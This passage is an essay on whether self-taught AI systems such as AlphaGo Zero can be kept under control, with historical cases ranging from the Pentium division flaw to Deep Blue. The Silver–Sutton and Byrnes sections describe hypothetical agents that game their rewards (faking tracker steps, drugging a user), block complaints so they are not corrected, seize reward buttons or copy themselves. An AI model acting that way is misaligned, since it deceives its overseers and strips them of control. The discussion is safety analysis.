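### Samuel's later judgment

Samuel did not change his mind. Artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man", according to the abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an older paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writing as an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He thought people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings.

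Samuel mostly liked the older paper, in which Wiener wrote that machines were dangerous because they embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not because they had a will of their own. Samuel thought this conclusion was still valid in 1981, and it also fits the war game and the bottle factory in Wiener's 1960 article quite well. So the two men agreed about most of what a machine is. They disagreed about how much damage a machine can do by faithfully carrying out a human mistake, and the absence of a will doesn't settle that.

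By 1981, experience seemed to support Samuel, since computers had done a great deal of good and had not run out of control. But Samuel himself observed that people mainly used them to store and process information. The automatic factory had come slowly because almost everyone had underestimated how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world, and especially to make it see. Wiener feared fast learning machines with the power to act, and hardly any existed yet, so the good record was weak evidence against those fears. Samuel also admitted that Wiener would have been far more afraid if he had foreseen how small and fast computer chips would become.

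### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

A more recent form of the view holds that programs like AlphaGo Zero are tools, very strong at one job and not dangerous outside it. This view doesn't depend on whether machines have wills. Within days of AlphaGo Zero's publication, it was debated by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to escape human control, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University.

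Yudkowsky and Hanson had earlier debated "foom", a scenario in which one AI system gains ability so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky recalled the debate, Hanson expected progress to come from accumulated knowledge and from specialized parts built by many companies. He doubted that the basic design of a single system would matter nearly as much.

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero counts against this view. Its makers discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player. A single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simpler design than its earlier programs, and without parts from a wide market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky's case for foom rested mostly on AI that improves itself, but Go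 programs advanced at a similar speed without self-improvement. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against that happening.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general intelligence, but he pointed out that people had taken centuries to learn the game. He suggested that Hanson might now say the wider world contains facts that even an extremely fast learner can't pick up quickly. In that case, Yudkowsky wrote, they should record this as an assumption on which the world's survival depends, and watch for evidence against it.

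Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could grow relative to everyone else, across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science has produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition to them. But most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. One more tool is therefore weak evidence about whether some final tool would let its owners overtake the world. Hanson granted that neither position was easy to prove wrong.

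Comparing AlphaGo Zero to a sorting program is fair in terms of scope, because a program can be superhuman at one task without threatening anyone. The comparison is less fair in terms of understanding, because a programmer knows how a sorting routine works, while AlphaGo Zero's developers understood its training method but not what it had learned about Go.

Hanson's point about complexity has also become harder to defend, because systems have become broader and more capable without more hand-built parts. AlphaZero and MuZero were steps in that direction, and language models have gone much further. By late 2026 general-purpose models had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Hanson had estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might be centuries away, which now looks far too long. His argument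 against foom doesn't depend on that estimate, though, because one system doesn't overtake the world if its rivals improve just as fast. Some evidence also counts against Yudkowsky. He had dismissed accumulated human skills as "crap", but the broadest systems so far began by learning from human text.

Even if Hanson is right, his conclusion is about how one AI compares with the rest of the world. A company can lose track of what its own program is doing long before that program can match everyone else's, and most practical questions about control arise at that smaller scale.

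### Why self-play worked so well in games

Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, examined what made AlphaZero's success possible. In *AlphaZero* (Bratko, 2018), he estimated that the program reached the strength of the best human chess players after about 6.9 million games against itself. A standard database of all the important games in human chess history held 7.1 million, though he allowed that the match might be a coincidence. People took more than a century to play those games, while AlphaZero played its own in about an hour and a half.

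It could do this because a computer can produce chess games with very little effort. The rules are simple and completely known, so a simulated game is as good as a real one, and each ends with a definite result. In most of science and industry, data is much harder to get. Bratko described a tracked robot for which nobody had an accurate simulator, so it had to learn from physical trials, each of which took time and wore out the parts. In medicine, researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. A program that gets few examples needs human knowledge, such as the laws of physics.

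Learning without human knowledge is less practical when trials are slow or expensive, so designers in those cases have good reason to supply the knowledge that AlphaZero did without.

Bratko also argued that board games are small worlds compared with those that physicists and biologists study, even though chess allows more than $10^{120}$ possible games. Mathematics weakens this argument, because it isn't a small world and AI now does very well at it. A computer can check a formal proof, much as it can score a finished game of Go. An easy, reliable way to score attempts seems to matter more than the size of the domain. His point about data still holds without the one about size, but the limit it describes shifts whenever someone builds a better simulator.

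Bratko did not claim that people understood what AlphaZero had learned. In one game against Stockfish, AlphaZero moved a rook one square and left a knight where Black could take it. Stockfish took the knight and appeared to be winning, but twenty moves later AlphaZero had a clear advantage. Bratko could suggest how the search might have found the idea, but he thought it very hard to explain clearly why the move was good. In Samuel's terms, giving up the knight was a subsidiary intention that followed from the goal of winning. Knowing that would not have helped anyone decide whether to let the program go ahead at move 19.

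Bratko judged AlphaZero by three standards that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A system meets the weak standard if it improves with experience. To meet the strong standard, it must also state what it has learned in explicit symbols, and to meet the ultra-strong standard, people must be able to use that statement to perform the task better themselves. Bratko wrote that AlphaZero was a tremendous success by the weak standard, but that its developers seemed to have paid no attention to the other two. Samuel's checkers program, with its printed weights, came close to meeting the strong standard, which may help explain Samuel's confidence.

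### Narayanan and Kapoor on control from outside

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend human control without assuming that anyone can understand a system's strategy. They set out their position in a 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology, and in a guide to it later that year. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. But they argue that its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that deployment gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to intervene. They also argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

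*AI as Normal Technology* treats chess as an exception, arguing that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks in which human limitations let AI leave people so far behind. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give chess as an example of a computational limit on human ability and medical research as an example of a knowledge limit. Calculating more helps a chess player a great deal, but it may do little for a researcher if the missing facts have to come from experiments that nobody has run. The argument isn't specific to self-play, because Deep Blue overcame the same human limit with an evaluation function that people wrote. It therefore gives no reason to consider AlphaZero more or less dangerous than Deep Blue.

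The claim that few tasks resemble chess has weakened, since parts of mathematics and programming now look more like chess than they did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also made two narrower predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their case for control does not depend on any of these claims. They expect AI to affect society gradually even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. Benchmark results therefore can't do much to confirm or refute that view, and the relevant evidence has to come from systems in use.

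They argue that people can control an AI system without first aligning it, or giving it the right values. They consider this possible without scientific breakthroughs and write that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A company might, for example, limit which accounts a program can reach, require a person to approve large payments, and keep a way to shut it off. A Go program is about the easiest system to control because it can only return a move. Control still takes work. Narayanan predicts that most tasks people do in future will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, which suggests that control could take a lot of labor even if it is not difficult.

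*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs. It also objects that effects that start gradually need not stay gradual, so a slow start doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The second objection does little to weaken the safety argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor keep it separate from their economic argument and say that a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

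Narayanan and Kapoor have since answered a critic who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far, but thought that its emerging abilities in areas such as hacking and biology justified extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies may release. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), sets out the costs of such measures and proposes making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. It also discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in this resilience. That reluctance is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because controls outside a system protect people only where someone has paid to build and maintain them.

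## The view that learning without human data could make control easier

There are two separate arguments that leaving human data out of training could make a system easier to control. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a system that knows little about people is worse at fooling them. Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions could notice when people object and change what it does. A system would struggle to have both advantages, because it can't tell that people object unless it has learned something about them.

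### Systems that know little about people

Ramana Kumar was a researcher at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They were writing about AI far more general than a game program. They used "human model" to mean whatever a system learns about what people prefer, approve of or do.

Their main example is a system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its builders test it on made-up city data, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and figures. If the system learned only about transit, a design that looks good is probably good. But if it also learned what people approve of, some designs may look good only because they appeal to the people checking them.

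Suppose 30 of every 100 transit designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. They approve 27 good designs and 14 bad ones, so about 66% of the approved designs are good. If the system learns the inspectors' tastes, so that 80% of its bad designs get through, they approve 27 good designs and 56 bad ones, and only about 33% of the approved designs are good. The system designs transit as well as before, but approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exams, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

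This problem did not arise when AlphaZero sacrificed a knight against Stockfish. The program had never learned what chess players admire, so nobody could suspect it of choosing the move to impress them, and the result of the game showed whether the sacrifice worked. A transit network has no final score, so evaluating one depends more on the inspectors' judgment.

Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. If builders fix every flaw they notice and run the system again, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this pressure to be weaker than in a system trained on human approval, because it applies only when someone debugs the system rather than throughout training.

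They also worried about ordinary programming mistakes. They thought a reversed sign, like the one in Samuel's give-away checkers, would do more harm in a powerful system if the objective concerned what people want rather than an abstract puzzle. A good psychological model of the people involved also makes it easier to break into secured computers, hide activity and manipulate people.

This argument depends on the system having no model of people, which is a stronger condition than having no human examples. An agent that deals with people every day will learn about them from experience. It might also learn deception without meeting them. Programs have matched or beaten the best human poker players through self-play, and good poker includes bluffing. So the argument is strongest for a system that works on something like theorems, where it neither meets people nor gains anything by misleading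 them.

### The cost of leaving people out

A system that knows nothing about people is hard to direct toward what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant imagined one that had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing. They could not see how access to it would reliably lead to a better future. People would have to specify each useful task precisely without referring to human preferences. Such specifications usually leave out something people care about, as the rules of Wiener's war game might have done.

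Human preferences are also difficult to keep out. A transit network exists for people to use, and even a puzzle contains a little information about whoever wrote it. Modeling people may make a system better at many jobs, so developers who avoid it could fall behind. Avoiding it also limits supervision, because a system will learn something about the people who correct its reasoning throughout training. Kumar and Garrabrant didn't consider their case decisive. They concluded that designers should choose early between modeling people very well and not modeling them at all.

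Leaving out human models therefore makes it easier to find out what a system is doing and harder to set its goal. The second effect doesn't matter in Go, because the score already captures everything people want from the program. For a transit network, the difficulty of setting the goal could easily outweigh the benefit.

### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton wanted to do without human data mainly because they think it limits what agents can do. An expert who rates an agent's proposals before they are tried will mark down good ideas the expert doesn't appreciate. They want agents to learn from measured consequences, which they call grounded rewards. A cooking assistant, for instance, would learn from whether the user enjoyed the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

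They acknowledged that this makes control harder in some ways. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. An agent that pursued a single measured quantity would also be hard to steer toward what a user wanted. To deal with this, they sketched a reward with two levels.

In their example, a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness". At the lower level, the agent receives a reward calculated from the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. At the upper level, the user's feedback changes how the system calculates that reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network for the calculation and give no formula, but a weighted sum of two of the measurements is enough to show the idea:

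$$r_w = w_1\times(\text{thousands of steps}) + w_2\times(\text{hours of sleep})$$

The agent looks for the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most reward under the current weights $w$. The upper level looks for weights whose policy leaves the user most satisfied, with $F$ standing for measured satisfaction:

$$\max_w F(\pi_w),\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_w(t)\Big]$$

Suppose both weights start at 1. A day with 14,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep earns 20, and a day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 16, so the agent pushes the user toward the harder routine. After a few weeks the user reports feeling exhausted, and the upper level changes the weights to 0.5 for steps and 2 for sleep. The harder day now earns 19 and the gentler one 20, so the agent changes its advice without the user having to work out how many steps are healthy.

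People therefore still take part in the training, but they give feedback on results instead of examples to copy. Silver and Sutton say that a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of autonomous learning this way. They think it could make agents safer than fixed programs, because an agent could recognize that its behavior was causing concern or distress and change it. In their example, if an agent started turning the world's resources into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it got far. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody exploits them, but say it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes quotes Silver as saying on DeepMind's podcast that he didn't want to claim "that we have the answers".

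### What the agent could do to the measurements

Byrnes objects that an agent can raise any measured signal by means nobody wanted. If "steps" means steps registered on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If this yields 60,000 steps alongside 8 hours of sleep, the day scores 68 under the original weights and 46 under the adjusted ones, far more than any routine without faked steps. Faking steps gives a higher score under any positive weight on steps. If steps are removed from the formula, sleep remains, and the agent could increase it by drugging the user. He argues that a sophisticated way of choosing among reward functions doesn't help if every one of them has a flaw like this.

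If the paint shaker were in the kitchen, the user would see it and complain, and that would work. But the system also receives the user's satisfaction as a measurement, and an agent that gains from fewer signs of distress can either remove the cause or stop the user from showing it. An agent that is good at reading distress also has the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant expected to make manipulation easier.

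The trouble gets worse if the agent can foresee the correction. In the fitness example, suppose the agent maximizes only reward under the original weights and knows that a complaint will change them. The new weights would make it switch to the gentler routine, which earns 16 a day under the original weights instead of 20. It would lose 4 points a day, so it has a reason to prevent the complaint. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's chapter allows a different reading, in which human feedback is the agent's overall objective. Such an agent would have a strong reason to take control of the feedback, though none to protect the old weights.

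So Byrnes's general argument about agents that plan around correction applies to the two-level reward too. He adds that correction comes too late for some actions, such as an agent copying itself to other computers or editing its own reward function.

How serious this is depends on what the agent can foresee and what it can do. A fitness assistant that only sends messages has few ways to silence a user, although it could still persuade them. Byrnes grants that a short-term goal, such as improving fitness over the next hour, might remove much of the incentive to seize control. But such a goal would also rule out the planning over months and years that Silver and Sutton consider a main attraction of their agents.

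Their remaining safety argument applies even if the reward is wrong. They expect the physical world to slow down AI that improves itself, because a new drug, for example, still needs trials that take time. That seems correct for drugs, but it doesn't apply where a computer can supply the experience. Silver and Sutton themselves report that AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

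### Whether gaming would hold agents back

The best reply to Byrnes came from a reader in the comments on his post. The reader argued that self-play worked so well in games partly because it is easy to build a game whose score an agent can't cheat. In open-ended work, an agent that games its reward will produce papers that look good and code that passes its tests, but neither will work. More training would only make the agent better at this. Companies might therefore be unable to build extremely capable agents until they had learned to specify rewards properly, and they could then use the same methods to specify how an agent should treat people.

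Byrnes answered that an easy way around this is to give a person a reward button to press only after confirming that the agent has succeeded, for instance when it has earned a billion dollars and the money is in the bank. The agent could learn to do valuable work without anyone having specified good values, at least until it could seize the button. He compared the arrangement to supplying someone with an addictive drug in return for obedience.

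The reader thought that waiting for people to grade results would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. They ended up disagreeing about how often checking a result is easier than producing it. Byrnes doubts that the button would work for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct.

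Byrnes seems right that commercial success doesn't require solving the whole problem. Customers pay for results they can check, but an agent that treats people well has to do so even when nobody is checking. The reader's argument still partly supports Silver and Sutton. Gaming that customers notice costs a company money, so developers have a reason to work on it while agents are still weak enough to correct. Nobody knows whether the methods that stop visible gaming would also stop hidden gaming. Byrnes expects developers to train away the early warning signs and believe they have fixed the problem, which is the same selection for unnoticed flaws that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

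Another reader questioned whether reward training produces such single-minded agents. It might instead build up a collection of attractions and aversions, as it seems to do in people. An agent like that might never consider the paint shaker, though its habits could also fail in situations unlike its training. Byrnes thinks some combination of reward function and training environment would probably produce an agent that is both highly capable and compassionate, since some people are both, but he objects that nobody has found such a combination.

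### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. It chose Google Cloud for its computing infrastructure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired six senior people it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind.

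The company intends to go further than the 2025 chapter did. Two partners at Sequoia, which co-led the investment, say the company's agent will have no pre-training on human data and nothing to imitate, and will learn in "a world built to teach it" (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). They expect such an agent to rediscover even language. The plan fits Kumar and Garrabrant's argument fairly well, because they thought an AI trained in an artificially generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

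Learning without human data suits the two-level reward less well. An agent that has never encountered people can't understand a request to improve someone's fitness, and it doesn't know what distress looks like. It would have to learn both after it had become capable, which is riskier than learning them earlier.

Silver has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Byrnes has asked him to publish pseudocode for a reward function, so that others can look for ways to game it. Huang and Lin's description of the company's plans includes no such pseudocode and doesn't mention safety.

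Training in an artificial world provides a practical safeguard by letting builders watch what an agent does before it can affect anyone. How much they learn depends on how closely that world resembles the real one, and Sutton's recent work gives a reason to doubt the safeguard. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto to build agents that learn on their own, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that one goal is an agent that runs on just 20 watts.

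Sutton and Javed believe in what they call the "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep learning. They discussed it on Sequoia's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. If they are right, an agent that behaved well in Silver's artificial world would meet situations outside it that its builders had never tested, and would change as it learned from them. The builders would have to keep watching the agent after release, when its mistakes affect real people.

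## How people kept control of automated arithmetic and hand-built game programs

Calculators and hand-built game programs are the usual examples of machines that stay under control. People explain this either by saying that engineers designed every step and so understand what the machine does, or by saying that somebody can check its results. These explanations lead to different expectations about AlphaGo Zero, whose makers could see who won a game but could not explain why it chose its moves. If understanding kept earlier machines safe, self-taught programs have lost the main safeguard, but if checking did, they still have it wherever their results can be checked.

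### Human computers and duplicate tables

Before machines could do arithmetic in bulk, governments employed people as "computers" to do it. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organized the production of enormous tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. Charles Babbage described the system in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight trained calculators used them to work out starting numbers. Another 60 to 80 people did the rest, almost entirely by adding and subtracting.

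The method of differences made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences rise by 2 each time. A worker who is given the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can extend the table by addition alone, without knowing what a square is. Logarithms need more columns of differences, and the pattern holds only approximately, so the trained calculators had to supply new starting values at intervals.

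Babbage reported that nine-tenths of the workers in the largest group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that these workers usually made fewer mistakes than the better educated ones. The accuracy of the tables didn't depend on the workers' understanding. De Prony had them produce two copies of the tables separately, and comparing the copies showed where someone had made a mistake.

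The method fails when both copies contain the same mistake. Dionysius Lardner, who wrote a long essay on Babbage's engines in 1834, recommended that people computing the same table use different methods, because they often made exactly the same error even when working independently. Copying also spread errors between tables. Babbage found that a set of logarithm tables printed in Chinese repeated mistakes from a Dutch table of 1628, so anyone who compared the two would have taken the mistakes for correct values. He designed his Difference Engine to print its results as well as calculate them, because people made many errors when copying figures or setting them in type.

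### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994, a year after Intel released its Pentium processor, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using one to study twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. He wanted the sum of their reciprocals, which mathematicians knew only roughly, so he couldn't look up the answer. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes the other checks he built in. The program also counted primes, so he could compare its counts with published ones. It computed each reciprocal twice, once with the processor's own circuits for fractional numbers and once with slower software that kept many more digits. He also ran the work on several computers.

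On June 13, 1994, Nicely's count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure. He suspected his own code, about 3,000 lines of it, and spent the summer searching for the error. He found an unrelated fault in his compiler, the program that translated the code for the machine. On October 4, after rewriting the code, he saw that the Pentium and an older Intel 486 gave different sums of reciprocals. He traced the difference to one pair of primes and found that the Pentium gave a wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. He then ruled out the compiler and the motherboard by trying other software, a colleague's new Pentium and a machine on display in an office supply store. By October 22, more than four months after the first wrong number, he was certain that the fault was in the chip.

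One of his checks failed for the reason Lardner had given. The high-precision software relied on the faulty circuits for a small part of its work, so it went wrong too. The two sums agreed to within normal rounding on the Pentium, and only a comparison with a different processor revealed the error.

*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) traces the chip's division errors to five wrong entries in a lookup table. The chip divided much as people do in school, producing one digit of the answer at a time, but in base 4. At each step it used the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor to look up the next digit in the table. The five entries held a 0 where they should have held a 2. When a division reached one of them, the chip subtracted nothing instead of twice the divisor, and the rest of the answer came out wrong.

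Anyone could test for the flaw with a short calculation, without knowing about the table. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives 1.33382 on a correct chip and 1.33374 on a flawed one. Multiplying the answer by 3,145,727 and subtracting the product from 4,195,835 should leave 0, but on a flawed Pentium it left 256.

Intel called the flaw "an extremely minor technical problem", according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). About one random division in nine billion went wrong, and Intel estimated that an average user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. Pratt objected that numbers in actual use are not random. When he started from the number 1 and kept adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the results, an error turned up every few minutes. IBM also disputed Intel's estimate. Nicely sided mostly with Intel, because he thought software was at least a thousand times more likely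 than the flaw to cause a wrong result on a Pentium. But the public was furious, and in December Intel offered to replace every flawed chip. It set aside $475 million for the cost.

Intel's engineers had chosen the division method and understood it, but they still missed the flaw. Pratt drew two lessons from this. Engineers who try to test every reachable part of a design will never test a part they wrongly believe unreachable. And a proof checked only by hand can do harm, because it makes a machine-checked proof seem unnecessary.

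Chipmakers turned to machine-checked proof in the years that followed. J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used a theorem prover to show that the division routine of AMD's K5 processor was correct, and Intel later replaced much of the testing of its Core i7's arithmetic with formal verification. Proof is attractive because it covers every case. Ignoring signs and exponents, there are about $2\times10^{31}$ pairs of double-precision numbers to divide, and testing them all at a billion a second would take some 600 trillion years.

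After Nicely found the error by checking, people could repair it because they understood its cause. Intel could correct the table, and within days of acknowledging his report it sent him a replacement chip that worked. For the old chips, Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler devised a software fix that multiplied both numbers in a division by a suitable constant whenever the divisor might trigger the error. AlphaGo Zero's network has no single entry that anyone could correct like this.

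### Students who used a faulty calculator

Nicely was an unusually careful user. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested how ordinary users behave. They told college students that they were trying out a tutoring program and gave them problems to solve with an on-screen calculator programmed to show some wrong answers. They counted as suspicious any student who retyped a calculation or entered the right answer despite the display.

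In the first study, the calculator added 15% to two answers. In the second, with 120 new students, the calculator added 120% to the same two answers. It also made two errors of a different kind: a wrong sign and a product larger than either of the numbers multiplied.

| Problem | Right answer | Answer shown | Suspicious calculator users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 (first study) | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
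| 6,766 ÷ 12 (first study) | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 1,994 − 1,942 (second study) | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (second study) | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 (second study) | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 (second study) | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

Half of the students in the second study saw the subtraction as a question about their grandmother's age, so the calculator's answer meant that she was 114.

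These figures probably overstate how many students would have avoided the error. Students who checked the answer by retyping the problem counted as suspicious, but they learned nothing because the calculator gave the same wrong answer every time. Like Nicely's high-precision software, this check relied on the machine it was supposed to test.

Students almost never checked the calculator's answers routinely. Among those with a working calculator, fewer than 2% retyped the subtraction and nobody retyped the division. Students looked again only if a number seemed odd to them, which happened more often to those who were better at mathematics. In a third study, a chance to win a $5 gift card raised scores on the mathematics questions but did not significantly raise suspicion. Students who became suspicious used the calculator just as often on later problems.

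The stakes were low and trusting a calculator is normally sensible, so the experiment doesn't show that a surgeon or air traffic controller would be equally careless. It is still a good reason to distrust any procedure that lists "a person reviews the output" as a safeguard without measuring how many errors the person catches.

A low detection rate is less worrying when a product has many users. If each user has a 7% chance of noticing a fault, and they notice independently, the chance that 100 users all miss it is below one in a thousand. It took only one mathematician to expose the Pentium's fault. But when a machine makes a decision once, in a situation that won't recur, only whoever is there at the time can review it.

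### Deep Blue's readable formula

A chess player can't check a move the way Nicely could check a division, because no published table or second processor gives the right answer in the middle of a game. But the builders of early game programs could read the formulas their programs used. Jonathan Schaeffer has written that for decades most programs scored positions by adding up a few easily identified features. Samuel's checkers program, with its printed weights, was one of them.

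Deep Blue came close to the limit of this approach. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the machine recognized some 8,000 features of a position and added up their values. A rook's value, for instance, depended on whether pawns of either color stood on its file (a column of the board), whether enemy pieces guarded the far end, and how close the file was to the center. It could be higher if the enemy king was near. People had invented most of these features and set most of the values by hand.

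This gave the builders a practical way to change how the machine played. After Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, they studied those games and others against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, then added features to address particular weaknesses. They also used an automatic tool to correct their own judgment, and found that they had set the values for pawns sheltering the king too low.

Reading the formula did not let them predict the moves. In the 1997 match Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, and its move depended on how the scores of all those positions combined. The search also ran on hundreds of processors, and small differences in timing affected which processor did what. Campbell and colleagues call the search non-deterministic and say this made faults much harder to track down. Turing's idea of predicting a machine by running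 an identical copy would not have worked reliably on Deep Blue.

Near the end of the first game of the 1997 match, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a strange rook move that lost at once. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio story by Foo (2014), Murray Campbell recalled that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, and "at the last second" switched to another. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. The move was random, the result of a bug.

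The writer Nate Silver later argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and that this contributed to his defeat in the match. The evidence for that is thin. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. In the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first dismissed even the claim that the move was random as nonsense. After another member quoted the book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, Hyatt accepted that the bug was real but still didn't believe it had rattled Kasparov. According to the book, the bug involved how the program managed its time, and it had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. It persisted for over a month before Joe Hoane fixed it the night after the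 first game.

The move that did upset Kasparov came in the second game, though some press accounts confuse the two moves. Instead of going after pawns that most programs of the time would have taken, Deep Blue made a quiet move that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov suspected that a grandmaster had stepped in. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that modern chess programs choose the same move. The log also supports the view that Deep Blue chose its own moves. The part Hyatt quoted, which covers the next move, shows that Deep Blue ranked the attack on the pawns highest until a deeper search lowered its score, and then switched.

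Deep Blue baffled people twice in two days, once through a bug and once through excellent play, and they could not tell which was which from the moves alone. Its makers could tell because they had the code and the logs. The readable evaluation function was not much help in explaining the random move, because the bug was in another part of the program.

### Endgame tables and solved checkers

Some positions in games do have a known right answer. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for the player about to move. The rules give the value of any finished position. For every other position $s$, with $s_a$ standing for the position after move $a$, the value under perfect play is

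$$V^*(s)=\max_a\bigl(-V^*(s_a)\bigr).$$

The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. A move is correct if it reaches this maximum.

In a chess ending with only four pieces, a computer can work out all of these values because there are at most $64^4$, or about 17 million, ways to place the pieces on the board. The program finds every checkmate, works back one move to find the positions that can force one, and repeats this step until it finds no new positions. The result is an endgame tablebase, a list of positions with the outcome of each and usually the number of moves to a win.

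Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, built a table of perfect play for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Experts believed the queen won easily. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes top players, including the former US champion Walter Browne, who agreed to show this against the table's defense and repeatedly failed. Browne later studied the ending and won a second attempt on the last of the 50 moves the rules allowed.

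Michie (1985) reports that two other experts, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, were upset by the experience and wanted the program to explain its strategy. Neither the program nor its author could, and the answer to every question was "It's in the table". The table held only outcomes, with no goals, threats or plans. A teacher would say that White must first drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, but no entry in the table contained such a goal.

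A tablebase is therefore as opaque as anything self-play has produced, and it contains no human chess knowledge beyond the rules. But a second program can check every entry. If an entry reads "White wins in 12 moves", the program can confirm that White has a move after which every reply leads to an entry of 11 or less. This check doesn't require knowing why the moves work. Deep Blue's builders also used tablebases to verify the human-written patterns they stored on its chips to help it judge common endings.

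In 2007 Schaeffer and his colleagues extended the method to a complete game. *Checkers Is Solved*, published in *Science*, proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about $5\times10^{20}$ positions, and the work took 18 years. The team built tables for every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until enough lines of play reached the tables to show how each side could avoid losing. This didn't require the value of every position. Samuel's program had been fallible, and nobody then could say for certain which moves were mistakes, but a computer can now identify them in many checkers positions.

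### Michie and Kopec on machines people cannot follow

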